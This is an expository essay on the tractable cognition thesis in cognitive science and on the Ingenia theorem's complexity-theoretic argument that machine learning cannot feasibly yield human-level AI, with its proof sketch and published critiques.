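# The tractable cognition thesis and complexity arguments against artificial general intelligence

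## What the tractable cognition thesis says

The tractable cognition thesis is the claim that human cognitive capacities compute only functions that a machine could compute with a realistic amount of time and memory. Cognitive scientists often describe a capacity, such as recognising a face or seeing an analogy, as a function from inputs to outputs. The thesis applies computational complexity theory, the study of how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, to these functions. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij named the thesis and gave it its present form, first in her dissertation, *Tractable Cognition* (2003), and then in a 2008 article, *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*. In 2024, she and five co-authors used complexity theory to argue that learning from data cannot feasibly produce human-level AI, a result they named the Ingenia theorem. Federico Adolfi and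 colleagues used it to study how hard it is to find circuits inside neural networks. Neither argument has the thesis as a premise.

### Tractable and intractable problems

A computational problem specifies the output required for each input, but not how to find it. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². For many problems, the only known methods guaranteed to work amount to trying combinations, and the number of steps grows like 2^n. At 10,000 steps per second, an input of size 50 takes a quarter of a second if the algorithm needs n² steps and about 35 centuries if it needs 2^n. Hardware a hundred times faster would let the exponential algorithm handle inputs only six or seven elements larger in the same time.

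Theorists can rarely prove that a problem has no fast algorithm, so they compare problems. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a way to solve X quickly using a solver for Y, so if X is hard, Y is too. The class P contains the problems a machine can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore make P and NP equal. Almost all computer scientists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of each size. Average-case hardness concerns typical inputs from a given distribution, and a problem can be hard in the worst case but easy on average.

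Van Rooij's running example is vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a network of n nodes contains k nodes that together touch every link. The problem is NP-hard. The obvious method is to try every set of k nodes. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are 1,000!/(10! × 990!) such sets, or about 2.6 × 10^23. At 10,000 tries per second, the search would take about 800 billion years.

A better method starts from a single link. At least one of its two ends must belong to the cover, so the algorithm tries each in turn. It adds that node to the cover, deletes the links the node touches, and looks for a cover of nine nodes for the links that remain. Each choice uses one of the ten places, so the tree of choices is at most ten levels deep and has at most 2^10 = 1,024 branches. Each branch takes about n steps, so the total is 2^k·n, or roughly a million steps, which takes under two minutes at the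 same speed.

The network is as large as before, but the steep growth now depends on k alone. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in n, where f can grow arbitrarily fast. Some problems are believed to have no such algorithm. One is dominating set, which asks for k nodes such that every node in the network is either one of them or a neighbour of one. Dominating set is W[1]-hard for k, which is the parameterized counterpart of being NP-hard. Exhaustive search for a solution takes on the order of n^k steps, or 10^30 for n = 1,000 and k = 10.

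### From limited minds to tractable functions

The argument for the thesis begins with the assumption that a cognitive capacity computes a function. Van Rooij means only that the system turns inputs into outputs, so the assumption covers neural networks and many dynamical models as well as symbol-manipulating programs. It does not cover a system that cycles through states forever without producing an output. The next premise is that minds are physical systems with limited time and memory, which hardly anyone disputes.

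The argument also relies on the invariance thesis, which holds that the running times of any two reasonable computing machines on a given problem differ by at most a polynomial amount. Reasonable machines include neural networks and parallel machines of realistic size. If this is right, a problem that needs exponential time on one such machine needs it on all of them, so the argument doesn't depend on what sort of machine the brain is. It follows that only tractably computable functions can describe cognitive capacities. The invariance thesis is a widely accepted hypothesis rather than a theorem, so this conclusion is a hypothesis too. It applies to the function a mind computes once it has a capacity, not to how the mind acquired that capacity through learning or evolution.

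Marcello Frixione argued in 2001 that "tractable" should mean computable in polynomial time, the usual definition in computer science, and van Rooij calls the resulting version of the thesis P-Cognition. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater had already used tractability to argue that logic-based models of everyday reasoning were untenable, because checking a set of beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. Van Rooij thought they concluded this much too quickly, since one hardness result cannot rule out a whole framework, and the Bayesian framework they preferred also has intractability results.

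Her deeper complaint is that P-Cognition excludes problems like vertex cover, even though a mind that only ever met covers of ten nodes could solve vertex cover on very large networks. Such a strict criterion risks rejecting true theories. She instead proposed FPT-Cognition, which holds that cognitive functions are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. Every polynomial-time problem also passes this test, so FPT-Cognition only adds to what P-Cognition allows. In a 2014 talk at the University of Groningen's *Grolog/AI event*, she still described P-Cognition as "overly restrictive". Szymanik and Verbrugge (2018), in *Tractability and the computational mind*, give an example from logic. Deciding whether a formula of length n with k distinct variables can be true takes about n·2^k steps, so a person could check quite a long formula if it had only three variables.

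The thesis is more useful for repairing theories than for rejecting them. A proof that a theory is NP-hard means that no mind computes the proposed function over all the inputs the theory allows. The theorist then looks for parameters that make the function tractable when they are small, and asks whether they are small in the situations people cope with. If they are, the theorist can keep the theory for a narrower domain and predict that performance should collapse when those parameters grow. If they are not, the theory needs revision. John Tsotsos had already done something similar for visual search, which is NP-complete when driven purely by the image. He kept his model and assumed that prior knowledge narrows the search.

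Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, extended this requirement to machines. Their "Tractable AGI thesis" holds that models of cognitive capacities in AI must also be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice, because computers are finite too. The thesis is a standard for choosing models worth further effort, and it does not imply that human-level AI is out of reach. They also draw on a theorem that a problem is fixed-parameter tractable exactly when a polynomial-time procedure can shrink any instance to an equivalent one whose size depends only on the parameter. For example, the vertex cover problem asks whether at most k nodes can be chosen so that every link in a network touches one of them. Any node with more than k links must be chosen, because otherwise all its neighbours would have to be. If more than k(k + 1) nodes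 are left after removing these nodes and any unlinked ones, there is no solution. For k = 10, that leaves at most 110 nodes to search, however large the original network was. Besold and Robere connect this with the way people simplify problems before solving them. The comparison is suggestive, but the theorem allows the shrunken instance to be exponentially large in k, and people's simplifications often change the answer.

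### Analogy as a worked case

One application of the thesis is to Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, which proposes that people form an analogy by matching the relations in one domain with those in another. When people compare the solar system with Rutherford's atom, for example, they match the sun with the nucleus, a planet with an electron, and the relation "revolves around" in one domain with the same relation in the other. A mapping is consistent if each item has at most one partner and the arguments of matched relations are also matched. The best mapping preserves the most higher-order relations, which are relations between relations, such as one fact causing another. Two structures of six nodes each permit 13,327 mappings, and with 18 or more nodes each, there are more possible mappings than seconds since the universe began. Finding the best mapping is NP-hard.

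People are nonetheless good at analogies, so something about their inputs must make the task easier. The programmers of an early structure-mapping system noticed that it ran quickly on the Rutherford analogy but slowly on one between a composer and a general. They suspected that the slowness came from structures that were repetitive or flat, with few relations between relations. Others pointed to working memory, which limits how many arguments a relation can have in someone's head. Van Rooij, Evans and colleagues (2008) tested these ideas in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*. They used proofs instead of timing programs, since a program may be slow only because it is badly written.

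| Parameter | Rutherford analogy | Composer–general analogy | Does a small value make the problem tractable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in each structure | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Nodes in the larger structure | 11 | 11 | Yes, but trivially: the whole input is then small |
| Nodes in the smaller structure | 9 | 11 | No |
| Height (levels of relations) | 3–4 | 1 | No |
| Flatness (nodes divided by height) | about 3 | 11 | No |
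| Arguments per relation | 2 | 2 | No |
| Repeats of a relation's label | 2 | 3 | No |
| Relations at the top level | 2–3 | 5 | No |

Most of the candidates that failed alone also failed in combination. The problem stays hard even when height, arguments per relation and label repeats are all small. A small number of objects is enough on its own to make the problem tractable, roughly because how a relation can be matched depends on how its arguments are matched, so pairing the objects settles much of the rest. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the object count explains why the composer analogy was slow. On this account, people who had built and run the software suspected the wrong features, which is evidence that the method is useful. But the explanation relies on two small examples, and results about how running time grows explain little about why one structure of 11 nodes takes longer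 than another.

A student thesis at Radboud University, *Why is a raven like a writing desk?* (2015), tested the result's prediction about people. Participants matched corresponding squares on the two sides of a divided screen. When there were more squares, they answered more slowly and found worse mappings. That fits FPT-Cognition, but it would also fit almost any account in which more items take more work. A sharper test would keep the number of objects fixed and increase the number of relations, because FPT-Cognition predicts only mild slowing in that case.

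### Objections

Parallel processing can cancel exponential growth in running time only if the number of processors also grows exponentially, and the brain would then run out of room. S processors cut the running time by a factor of S at best, so a hundred billion perfectly coordinated processors would let a 2^n search handle inputs only about 37 elements larger in the same time. As far as it goes, this seems to me a decisive reply to the common first objection that the brain works in parallel, while complexity theorists reason about machines that take one step at a time.

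Heuristics are a harder case, because people may never solve the intractable problem and instead use quick methods that usually do well. For vertex cover, a greedy method that keeps taking the node with the most remaining links finishes in about n² steps, but it does not solve the problem because its covers can be larger than necessary. Van Rooij answers that if a mind runs the greedy method, it computes the function defined by that method's outputs, and the theory should state that function. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, call it "dysfunctional" to keep the intractable theory and pair it with a heuristic, and they recommend revising the theory instead.

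Bayesian modellers make a more careful claim, that the mind approximates the ideal answer. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) replied by analysing a computation that many such models share. Given some observations and a network of probabilistic dependencies, the computation finds the most probable combination of truth values for a set of hypotheses. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination whose probability is close to the maximum, or one whose probability is at least q, for any q between 0 and 1. Kwisthout later distinguished four senses of approximation (by value, structure, rank and expectation) in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, and argued that all are intractable in general.

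Yet modellers run approximation algorithms every day and find them fast. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the algorithms do well on the inputs for which the problem is easy. For instance, even the exact computation is tractable if the network of dependencies is close enough to tree-shaped. The two sides therefore disagree less than it appears, since both accept that minds use inexact methods. The critics add that the restriction on inputs, not the inexactness, makes the computation tractable, and that a modeller who relies on a restriction should say what it is.

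Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that appealing to evolution does not settle the matter either. They examined three proposals: that minds make the best use of limited computation, that they use a toolbox of simple heuristics, and that they consist of many specialised modules. Each proposal, they argue, moves the intractability from the thinker to the evolutionary process that had to produce such a mind.

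The objection about worst cases is stronger, because an NP-hard problem can still have an algorithm that is fast on nearly every input people meet. Van Rooij responds that if the worst inputs never occur, the theory covers too many inputs, and the theorist should exclude them and analyse the worst case of the rest. She adds that worst-case and average-case measures often agree: finding one particular subset among all subsets of n elements takes 2^n checks at worst and about half as many on average, which is still exponential. But that example concerns blind search, and the measures diverge for clever algorithms. She grants that they can diverge when some inputs are much likelier than others, and that the real distribution is often unknown. The inputs people meet may also be easy for reasons that no simple parameter captures, in which case the theorist has no clear way to define which inputs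 to exclude.

Another objection is that everyday inputs are small, whereas complexity results describe growth without limit. Szymanik and Verbrugge defend unbounded inputs as an idealisation, like point masses in physics or sentences of any length in linguistics. Besold and Robere interpret a hardness result as a limit on the size of instance that a finite system can solve comfortably, but the result alone does not show where that limit lies. By 2001, computer scientists had cut the exponential part of the vertex cover search from 2^k to 1.28^k. For k = 100, this reduces it from about 10^30 to 5 × 10^10, although the problem remained NP-hard. Van Rooij agrees that intractability is no issue where the whole input is small; under FPT-Cognition, the input size itself then counts as the small parameter.

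Van Rooij concedes that the word "small" makes the thesis less formal. The function f can be derived mathematically, but only psychological research can establish the range of k. Modest changes in k greatly affect the running time. With 1,000 nodes and 10,000 steps per second, the 2^k·n search takes under two minutes for k = 10 and 29 hours for k = 20. Besold and Robere note that most known algorithms of this kind have reasonable growth functions, but they grant that it takes judgement to call a problem efficiently solvable on these grounds. The vagueness is tolerable as long as researchers measure the parameter, but it becomes a fault if they call the parameter small only because people succeed at the task.

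### How well the thesis fits the evidence

Szymanik and Verbrugge compared complexity results with experiments in several areas, and the fit is uneven. It is good for quantifiers (words such as "most" and "some"), where the line between tractable and intractable constructions predicts how hard people find them to process. The evidence on category learning is mixed. Jacob Feldman found that, across an extended set of categories, the length of the shortest logical formula for a category accounted for half the variation in how hard people found it to learn. This supports describing categories logically, but it does not test whether the line between tractable and intractable matters. A later Bayesian analysis found that intractable languages of thought matched people's answers better than one well-known tractable language did.

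Reasoning about other minds fits the thesis worst. In a false-belief task, a child hears a story and says what a character wrongly believes. Iris van de Pol and colleagues proved that the general problem of tracking such beliefs is complete for PSPACE, a class that contains NP and probably much harder problems. The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if both the number of updates and the number of events per update stay small, as they do in standard experiments, which is consistent with FPT-Cognition. But the depth of nesting (what Ayla thinks Murat thinks) hardly affects the mathematical difficulty, whereas children manage one level at about age four and two levels only between five and seven.

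Turn-taking games show the reverse mismatch, a tractable problem that people find hard. Working backwards from the end of the game finds the best moves in polynomial time, yet children learn to reason this way about opponents a few years after they pass the two-level belief tasks, and untrained adults do poorly. Szymanik and Verbrugge suspect that working memory limits performance, because players must store intermediate results and retrieve them at the right moment. These mismatches don't refute the thesis, which says that human cognitive capacities must be tractable, not that people find every tractable problem easy. But they do mean that a problem's complexity class is a poor guide to how hard people will find it.

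To refute the thesis, someone would have to find a capacity that people exercise reliably on inputs where every relevant parameter is large. Even then, van Rooij holds that a computational psychologist should conclude either that the model misdescribes the task or that the criterion of tractability is wrong. Isaac, Szymanik and Verbrugge (2014) argue similarly in *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* that if people seem to solve a problem that has no efficient solution, they are probably solving a simpler one. Almost no single experiment could therefore refute the thesis, which works more like a rule for building theories than a prediction. Van Rooij does accept that a long record of human capacities that no tractable description fits would count against the computational view behind the thesis.

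## The Ingenia theorem and its proof

The tractable cognition thesis limits what a finished mind can compute. It does not address how hard it is to find a program that behaves like a person, given only examples of human behaviour. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that this search is infeasible. The paper disputes the claim that machine learning will soon and inevitably produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can apply any belief to any new problem, as people can. It formalises the learning task as a problem called AI-by-Learning and proves that the problem is intractable. This result, the Ingenia theorem, is named after the fictional engineer in the paper's thought experiment.

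### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia is a hypothetical engineer who wants to build a program that behaves like a human being. The data are pairs of a situation and a behaviour that people might display in it. Ingenia can draw as many pairs as needed from the true distribution of human behaviour, D, without measurement error or sampling bias, whereas real engineers mostly train their systems on text and images scraped from the internet, stripped of context. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The theorem assumes these ideal conditions to establish a lower bound on the task's difficulty. If the task is infeasible under them, it should be at least as hard under worse ones.

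In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might display in situation s. The program can have at most K bits, which represents the memory Ingenia can afford. The programming language must be able to express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or something equivalent. AI-by-Learning is then the following problem:

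> Given K and a way to sample from D, find a program A of length at most K that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies
>
> Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random is acceptable, and in the formula this probability is the same in every situation. The program must beat random choice by a margin of ε(n), and δ(n) is the probability that the learning method finds such a program. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be very small, as long as they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large.

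Suppose there are 512 possible behaviours and 64 of them are acceptable in any given situation. Random choice then succeeds 12.5% of the time. If n = 100 and both ε and δ equal 1/n, Ingenia's program has to succeed 13.5% of the time, and the learning method may fail to find such a program in 99 of 100 attempts. With ε = 1/n², a success rate of 12.51% would be enough. Such a program would not be human-like, but the requirement is deliberately low. A method that reliably produced human-level AI would easily meet it, so a proof that no fast method can meet it also applies to more ambitious goals.

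### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each sample pairs an n-bit input with a label of 0 or 1. The solver receives a way to draw samples, a length limit k, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- Some efficient program of length at most k always predicts the label correctly.
- No program of length at most k, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

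The solver has to decide whether a perfect short program exists or every short program is right with probability at most slightly above one half. For n = 100 and c = 0.1, the margin above one half is about 10^−19, so in the second case no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss.

The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that telling even such different cases apart is NP-hard, settling a question that had been open for three decades. Most proofs in complexity theory would still work if every machine could instantly get answers to some extra problem. The theorist Ko had shown that no proof of that kind could establish that learning short programs is NP-hard, so Hirahara had to find a different kind.

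Hirahara's reductions make random choices, so a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance would give every problem in NP a fast randomised algorithm that is correct with high probability. Calling Perfect-vs-Chance intractable assumes that some problem in NP has no such algorithm. This assumption is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. Most complexity theorists believe it, but it is unproved, and the Ingenia theorem depends on it.

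The problem is hard because the program's length is limited. In Hirahara's construction, the perfect program can follow a very simple rule, which is to answer 1 if an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, quickly finds a rule of this kind that fits the samples. Hirahara explains that the hard part is deciding whether a short program can express such a rule. Writing down which of the n input bits to check takes about n bits, so Gaussian elimination would solve the problem if the limit were well above n. In the hard instances, the limit must therefore be no more than roughly n, the length of the description of a single situation.

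That is a much tighter limit than the memory of a real computer. The Ingenia theorem covers larger memories only because a method that works for every K must also work for small ones. Theorists have proved that learning can be hard without a tight limit, but they relied on assumptions about cryptography, not on the hardness of NP. Hirahara cites evidence that the simpler kinds of reduction cannot be used to prove this from the hardness of NP unless a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is false.

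### The reduction

Suppose that some learning method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time. Van Rooij and colleagues use it to build a fast solver for Perfect-vs-Chance, which works as follows:

1. Treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. With two possible behaviours, of which one is right, random choice succeeds half the time.
2. Run the learning method on samples from the given distribution. It returns a program A.
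3. Draw fresh samples and count how often A predicts the label.
4. Repeat the run and the test many times, and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program does noticeably better than chance, answer that a perfect short program exists. Otherwise, answer that no short program beats chance.

If a perfect short program exists, each run of the learning method has a probability of at least δ of returning a program that beats chance by ε, so enough runs make a success almost certain. If no short program beats chance, the learning method cannot return one that does, because everything it returns has at most k bits. The programs are tested on fresh samples because a program could score well on its training data by memorising it.

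With n = 100 and ε = 1/100, the solver must distinguish a program that is right 51% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time, so it can set its threshold at 50.5%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the probability that m samples mislead the solver is at most e^(−2m × 0.005²). The bound falls to 1% when m = ln(100)/(2 × 0.005²), or about 92,000 fresh samples.

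Those samples test only one program, and the solver has to test many. If δ is also 1/100, it needs 459 runs for a 99% chance that at least one succeeds. A 1% error rate per test would then almost guarantee that some useless program passed by luck. To keep that total risk at 1%, each test needs about 215,000 samples, or about 99 million in all. There are about 10^30 possible situations of 100 bits, so the solver looks at a tiny fraction of them. If ε and δ shrink like 1/n, the number of test samples grows only a little faster than n³.

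The rest of the solver therefore runs in polynomial time, provided that the programs the learning method returns do too. If the learning method also ran in polynomial time, the solver would decide Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, contrary to Hirahara's result. So, given the assumption about randomised algorithms, no polynomial-time method solves AI-by-Learning.

The argument needs a learning method that works on any distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The paper itself describes that problem as "somewhat unnatural", with no special connection to human cognition. Critics such as Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, dispute whether D can stand for both an arbitrary distribution and human behaviour.

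### Finding a program and running it

Van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia to consider only programs that run in polynomial time, so the difficulty is in finding a program rather than running it. The result would therefore hold even if all human cognition were tractable. A program can be easy to run but hard to find. For example, applying Hirahara's odd-or-even rule to an input takes at most about n steps, but deciding whether a short program can express the rule is NP-hard.

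The theorem and the tractable cognition thesis use different standards of feasibility. In 2008, van Rooij was willing to keep an NP-hard theory of the mind if it was fixed-parameter tractable for small parameters, whereas the 2024 article infers infeasibility from NP-hardness alone. K is one parameter that would make AI-by-Learning fixed-parameter tractable, because a learner could test every program of up to K bits, and the number of these depends only on K. This does not help in practice, because there are already more than 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and the article's example of a neural network has tens of millions of parameters. The theorem does not rule out a more useful parameter, which some regularity in human behaviour might supply.

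### What the authors conclude

Their main conclusion is that AGI is not inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed in practice is claiming to have a tractable procedure that provably finds the object if it exists, and the theorem shows that no such procedure exists. This is a demanding reading of "inevitable". Company leaders who use the word are usually extrapolating from recent progress, not claiming to have a provably reliable algorithm, and a method without any guarantee can still succeed. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. The theorem does not give such a probability. It rules out a fast method that works on every instance, but does not determine how likely a given method is to work on a particular instance.

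They call existing AI systems "decoys". In their view, no real system can have solved the learning problem, because each comes from either a tractable procedure or a longer one that its makers cut short. They accept that the problem may be solvable for very simple situations, but argue that the computation required becomes astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. They expect systems that look human in casual use to fail rigorous tests, and cite studies of speech recognition and language in which systems did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an immature but steadily improving technology would fail such tests too.

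They add that however much AI improves, it will be wrong in exponentially many situations. But the number of situations is itself exponential, so a program that behaved acceptably in 99% of all 100-bit situations would still fail in about 10^28 of them. The theorem only requires a success rate slightly above chance, so their claim that existing systems fall short of it is much stronger than the claim that these systems make many mistakes.

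"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" argues that engineers could not avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece. It says that capacities such as language, reasoning and perception are already domain-general, meaning that their inputs can come from any area of life, so modelling even one of them runs into the same difficulty. It adds that if engineers could quickly build models of smaller parts, they could not also have a quick way to assemble them, because the two steps together would be a tractable way to model all of cognition. This reasoning is sound if the theorem applies to real AI, but it shows only that at least one of the steps must be intractable, not which one. It also does not rule out building useful systems for particular tasks.

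Their argument is compatible with the view that the mind is a kind of computer. They assume for the sake of argument that human behaviour comes from a computational process, which guarantees that a suitable program exists, and they accept that such a program is possible in principle. But they reject "makeism", their term for the view that cognitive scientists can build cognition in a machine and thereby explain it. They would rather use computation to test and repair theories, as van Rooij recommended in 2008, and that method does not depend on the Ingenia theorem.

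In 2026, van Rooij and Guest restated the argument for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*). They wrote that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI, and that researchers should not use AI systems in place of human participants in experiments. The theorem alone does not establish the claim about the sun, because a hardness result does not show how large n must be before the computation takes astronomically long.

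The restatement is more careful about what AI systems can do. In a footnote to the preprint, van Rooij and Guest limit the theorem to human-level performance "in a domain-general sense" and allow that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on well-circumscribed tasks. Many psychology experiments consist of such tasks, and for these their advice rests on a separate argument, that prediction is not explanation, which would hold even if AI-by-Learning were easy. People used tables to predict the tides long before they knew that the moon's gravity causes them, and a system that predicted human behaviour perfectly could likewise leave it unexplained.

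## Whether the theorem applies to real AI systems

The Ingenia theorem concerns a formal learning problem. Anyone who concludes from it that machine learning cannot feasibly produce human-level AI has to accept four claims:

1. No fast method can learn from every distribution that some short program predicts.
2. Human behaviour is one of the distributions on which fast methods fail.
3. Developers of human-level AI have to solve this learning problem.
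4. Real situations are large enough for the growth in computation to matter.

Given the usual assumption about NP, the proof establishes only the claim about every distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues argue informally for the other claims, of which the one about human behaviour is the weakest.

### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, disputed that claim in a 2024 preprint. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem, published the critique in 2026. Guerzhoy's main point is that the symbol D has two meanings. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviours. In the proof, D is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, as long as a computer can sample from it in polynomial time.

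Neither meaning of D gives the claimed result. If D is arbitrary, AI-by-Learning is the general problem of learning an efficient program from examples. The theorem then implies that some efficient programs are infeasible to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s. If D is human behaviour, the reduction does not work, because a method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because puzzles of its type are NP-complete. Some puzzles of that type have a structure that makes them easy.

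The proof never uses the fact that the data come from people. If it showed that human behaviour is infeasible to learn, it would show the same of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which neural networks were already doing well in 2012. It would also show that it is infeasible to learn to sort pictures by whether their average brightness is above or below a threshold, yet a simple method can learn this for pictures of any size. This second example answers the possible objection that ImageNet's photographs have a fixed size, whereas the theorem is about what happens as inputs grow.

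This gap also makes it doubtful that the theorem sets a lower bound on how hard the real task is. Ingenia's task is easier than an engineer's because it comes with perfect data and a guaranteed solution, but harder because the method must cope with any distribution. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

No theorem of this kind could hold for human behaviour alone. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program generates that behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored its data and printed this program would solve the problem at once, provided K was large enough. It doesn't matter that nobody knows the program, because the theorem is about whether a fast method exists. A meaningful hardness result would have to cover a family of distributions broad enough that no single memorised answer works for all of them, but narrow enough that each resembles human behaviour.

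As of December 2026, van Rooij and her co-authors do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy.

### What a repair would need

Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour that reflects how structured that behaviour is. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess. The requirement that a computer can sample D quickly excludes very little. It allows distributions full of ungrammatical strings that nobody would write, and others in which a cryptographic function designed to look random generates every behaviour.

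A repair to the argument might instead use people's ability to follow instructions. If people can carry out any algorithm, some of their behaviour should be as hard to learn as algorithms in general. Guerzhoy replies that people need pen and paper for long calculations, and that the steps they write down could make learning easier. Leaving those steps out can make the problem unnatural. For example, nobody expects a machine to predict a message encrypted with a secret random key. People may also follow only algorithms similar to known ones, whose code may be in the training data.

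This repair also needs more than a hard subset of situations, because the theorem only requires a program to beat chance slightly across all situations. If 1% of human behaviour were completely unpredictable, a program could still do well on the other 99%.

Any repair would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filters across a whole image, so learning a pattern in one corner helps them recognise it elsewhere. This suits photographs but would be useless for arbitrary strings of bits. The "no free lunch" theorems imply that no method is better than another across all possible problems, yet for any particular computable function some method works well. The Ingenia proof covers methods with every possible bias, but it requires success on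 every distribution, which removes the advantage of a bias that suits one of them. Guerzhoy grants that researchers may never find a good bias for human behaviour in general, but nobody has proved that they can't.

### Program length and average-case hardness

The proof also depends on K, the limit on the program's length. In Hirahara's hard instances, K is at most roughly n, the length of a single situation, but real systems can use much longer programs. A network with 50 million 32-bit parameters takes up 1.6 billion bits. If each situation is a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it takes up 1.2 million bits, so the program is over a thousand times longer. Hirahara describes the result as "somewhat close" to improper learning, in which the learner may return any efficient program. Because the result falls short of improper learning, it does not establish hardness for engineers with plenty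 of memory.

Even with longer programs, some distributions remain hard to learn if cryptography is secure. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) cites Kearns and Valiant's proof that a fast method for learning circuits in general would break cryptography, so the known hard cases resemble ciphers.

A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Fortnow also proves that the efficient model with the smallest error on such cipher-like strings must be almost identical to one that predicts fair coin tosses. This model misses the hidden rule, but so would a person looking at the same strings. Failure on such data therefore does not imply failure on the rest of human behaviour.

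With long programs allowed, proving that learning is NP-hard would require a breakthrough. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) prove that if NP were easy on average, a single efficient algorithm could learn to predict the output of any efficient random process. Easy on average means that fast algorithms solve NP problems on nearly all inputs from any distribution a computer can sample. A proof that this kind of learning is NP-hard would therefore show that if NP is easy on average, it is also easy in the worst case, and whether that is true is a major open problem.

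The number of observations their algorithm needs grows in proportion to the length of the program that generates the data, not exponentially with the size of a situation. These results suggest that the obstacle to scaling up would be computation rather than data, whereas Van Rooij and colleagues write that it would take astronomical amounts of both samples and time.

Another result in the same paper needs no unproven assumption. It implies that an efficient algorithm can predict a sequence bit by bit, to any fixed accuracy, exactly when efficient programs can encode each block of the sequence, given the earlier blocks, in close to the fewest bits possible. Hirahara and Nanashima cite experiments by Blier and Ollivier in which deep learning models compressed their training data very well, even counting the models' own parameters. To prove that human behaviour is hard to learn in this sense,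 someone would have to show that efficient programs cannot compress it this well. The experiments are evidence against hardness, but they do not settle the matter, because nobody knows the fewest bits that could encode human behaviour.

*A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, by Hirahara and Nanashima, comes closer to a relevant theorem because it concerns typical data. It proves that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate the length of the shortest program that fits the data about as well as possible. But such a result still would not establish that human behaviour is among the hard distributions.

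### Whether developers face this problem

In AI-by-Learning, the learner gets only samples and has to succeed whatever distribution they come from. Developers know a lot about where their data come from, and their systems don't need to learn every skill by imitation. Fortnow points out, for example, that neural networks are notoriously bad at multiplying large numbers but can write code that does it. Developers also don't need a guarantee, since one success on one distribution would be enough.

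*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a claim that a finished system is AGI must specify the tasks and how often each one comes up. It proves that, over all possible mixtures of a fixed set of tasks, a system's worst average score equals its score on its worst single task. Suppose a system scores 99% on 999 tasks and zero on one other. It averages 98.9% if all the tasks are equally common, but zero if only the last one ever comes up. To do well on every mixture, a system must have no weak task, and people do not meet that standard either.

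Developers cannot avoid the theorem by aiming for systems that do tasks well rather than systems that behave like people. In most situations, competent behaviour is also something a person might do, so a generally capable system would easily beat chance at matching human behaviour. If human behaviour were a hard distribution, the theorem would count against capable systems too.

### Minds that already exist

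Human minds exist, so some process must have produced them. Guerzhoy (2026) builds a dilemma on this fact in the workshop paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If minds arose physically, and no physical process can feasibly produce beings with human-level language unless P = NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. Of the two, Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP differ than accept the unlikely event.

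An online essay, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, proposes that evolution produced intelligence through unlikely luck, and that we observe this success only because otherwise nobody would exist to observe anything. Even on this view, advanced AI could be built by reverse engineering the brain.

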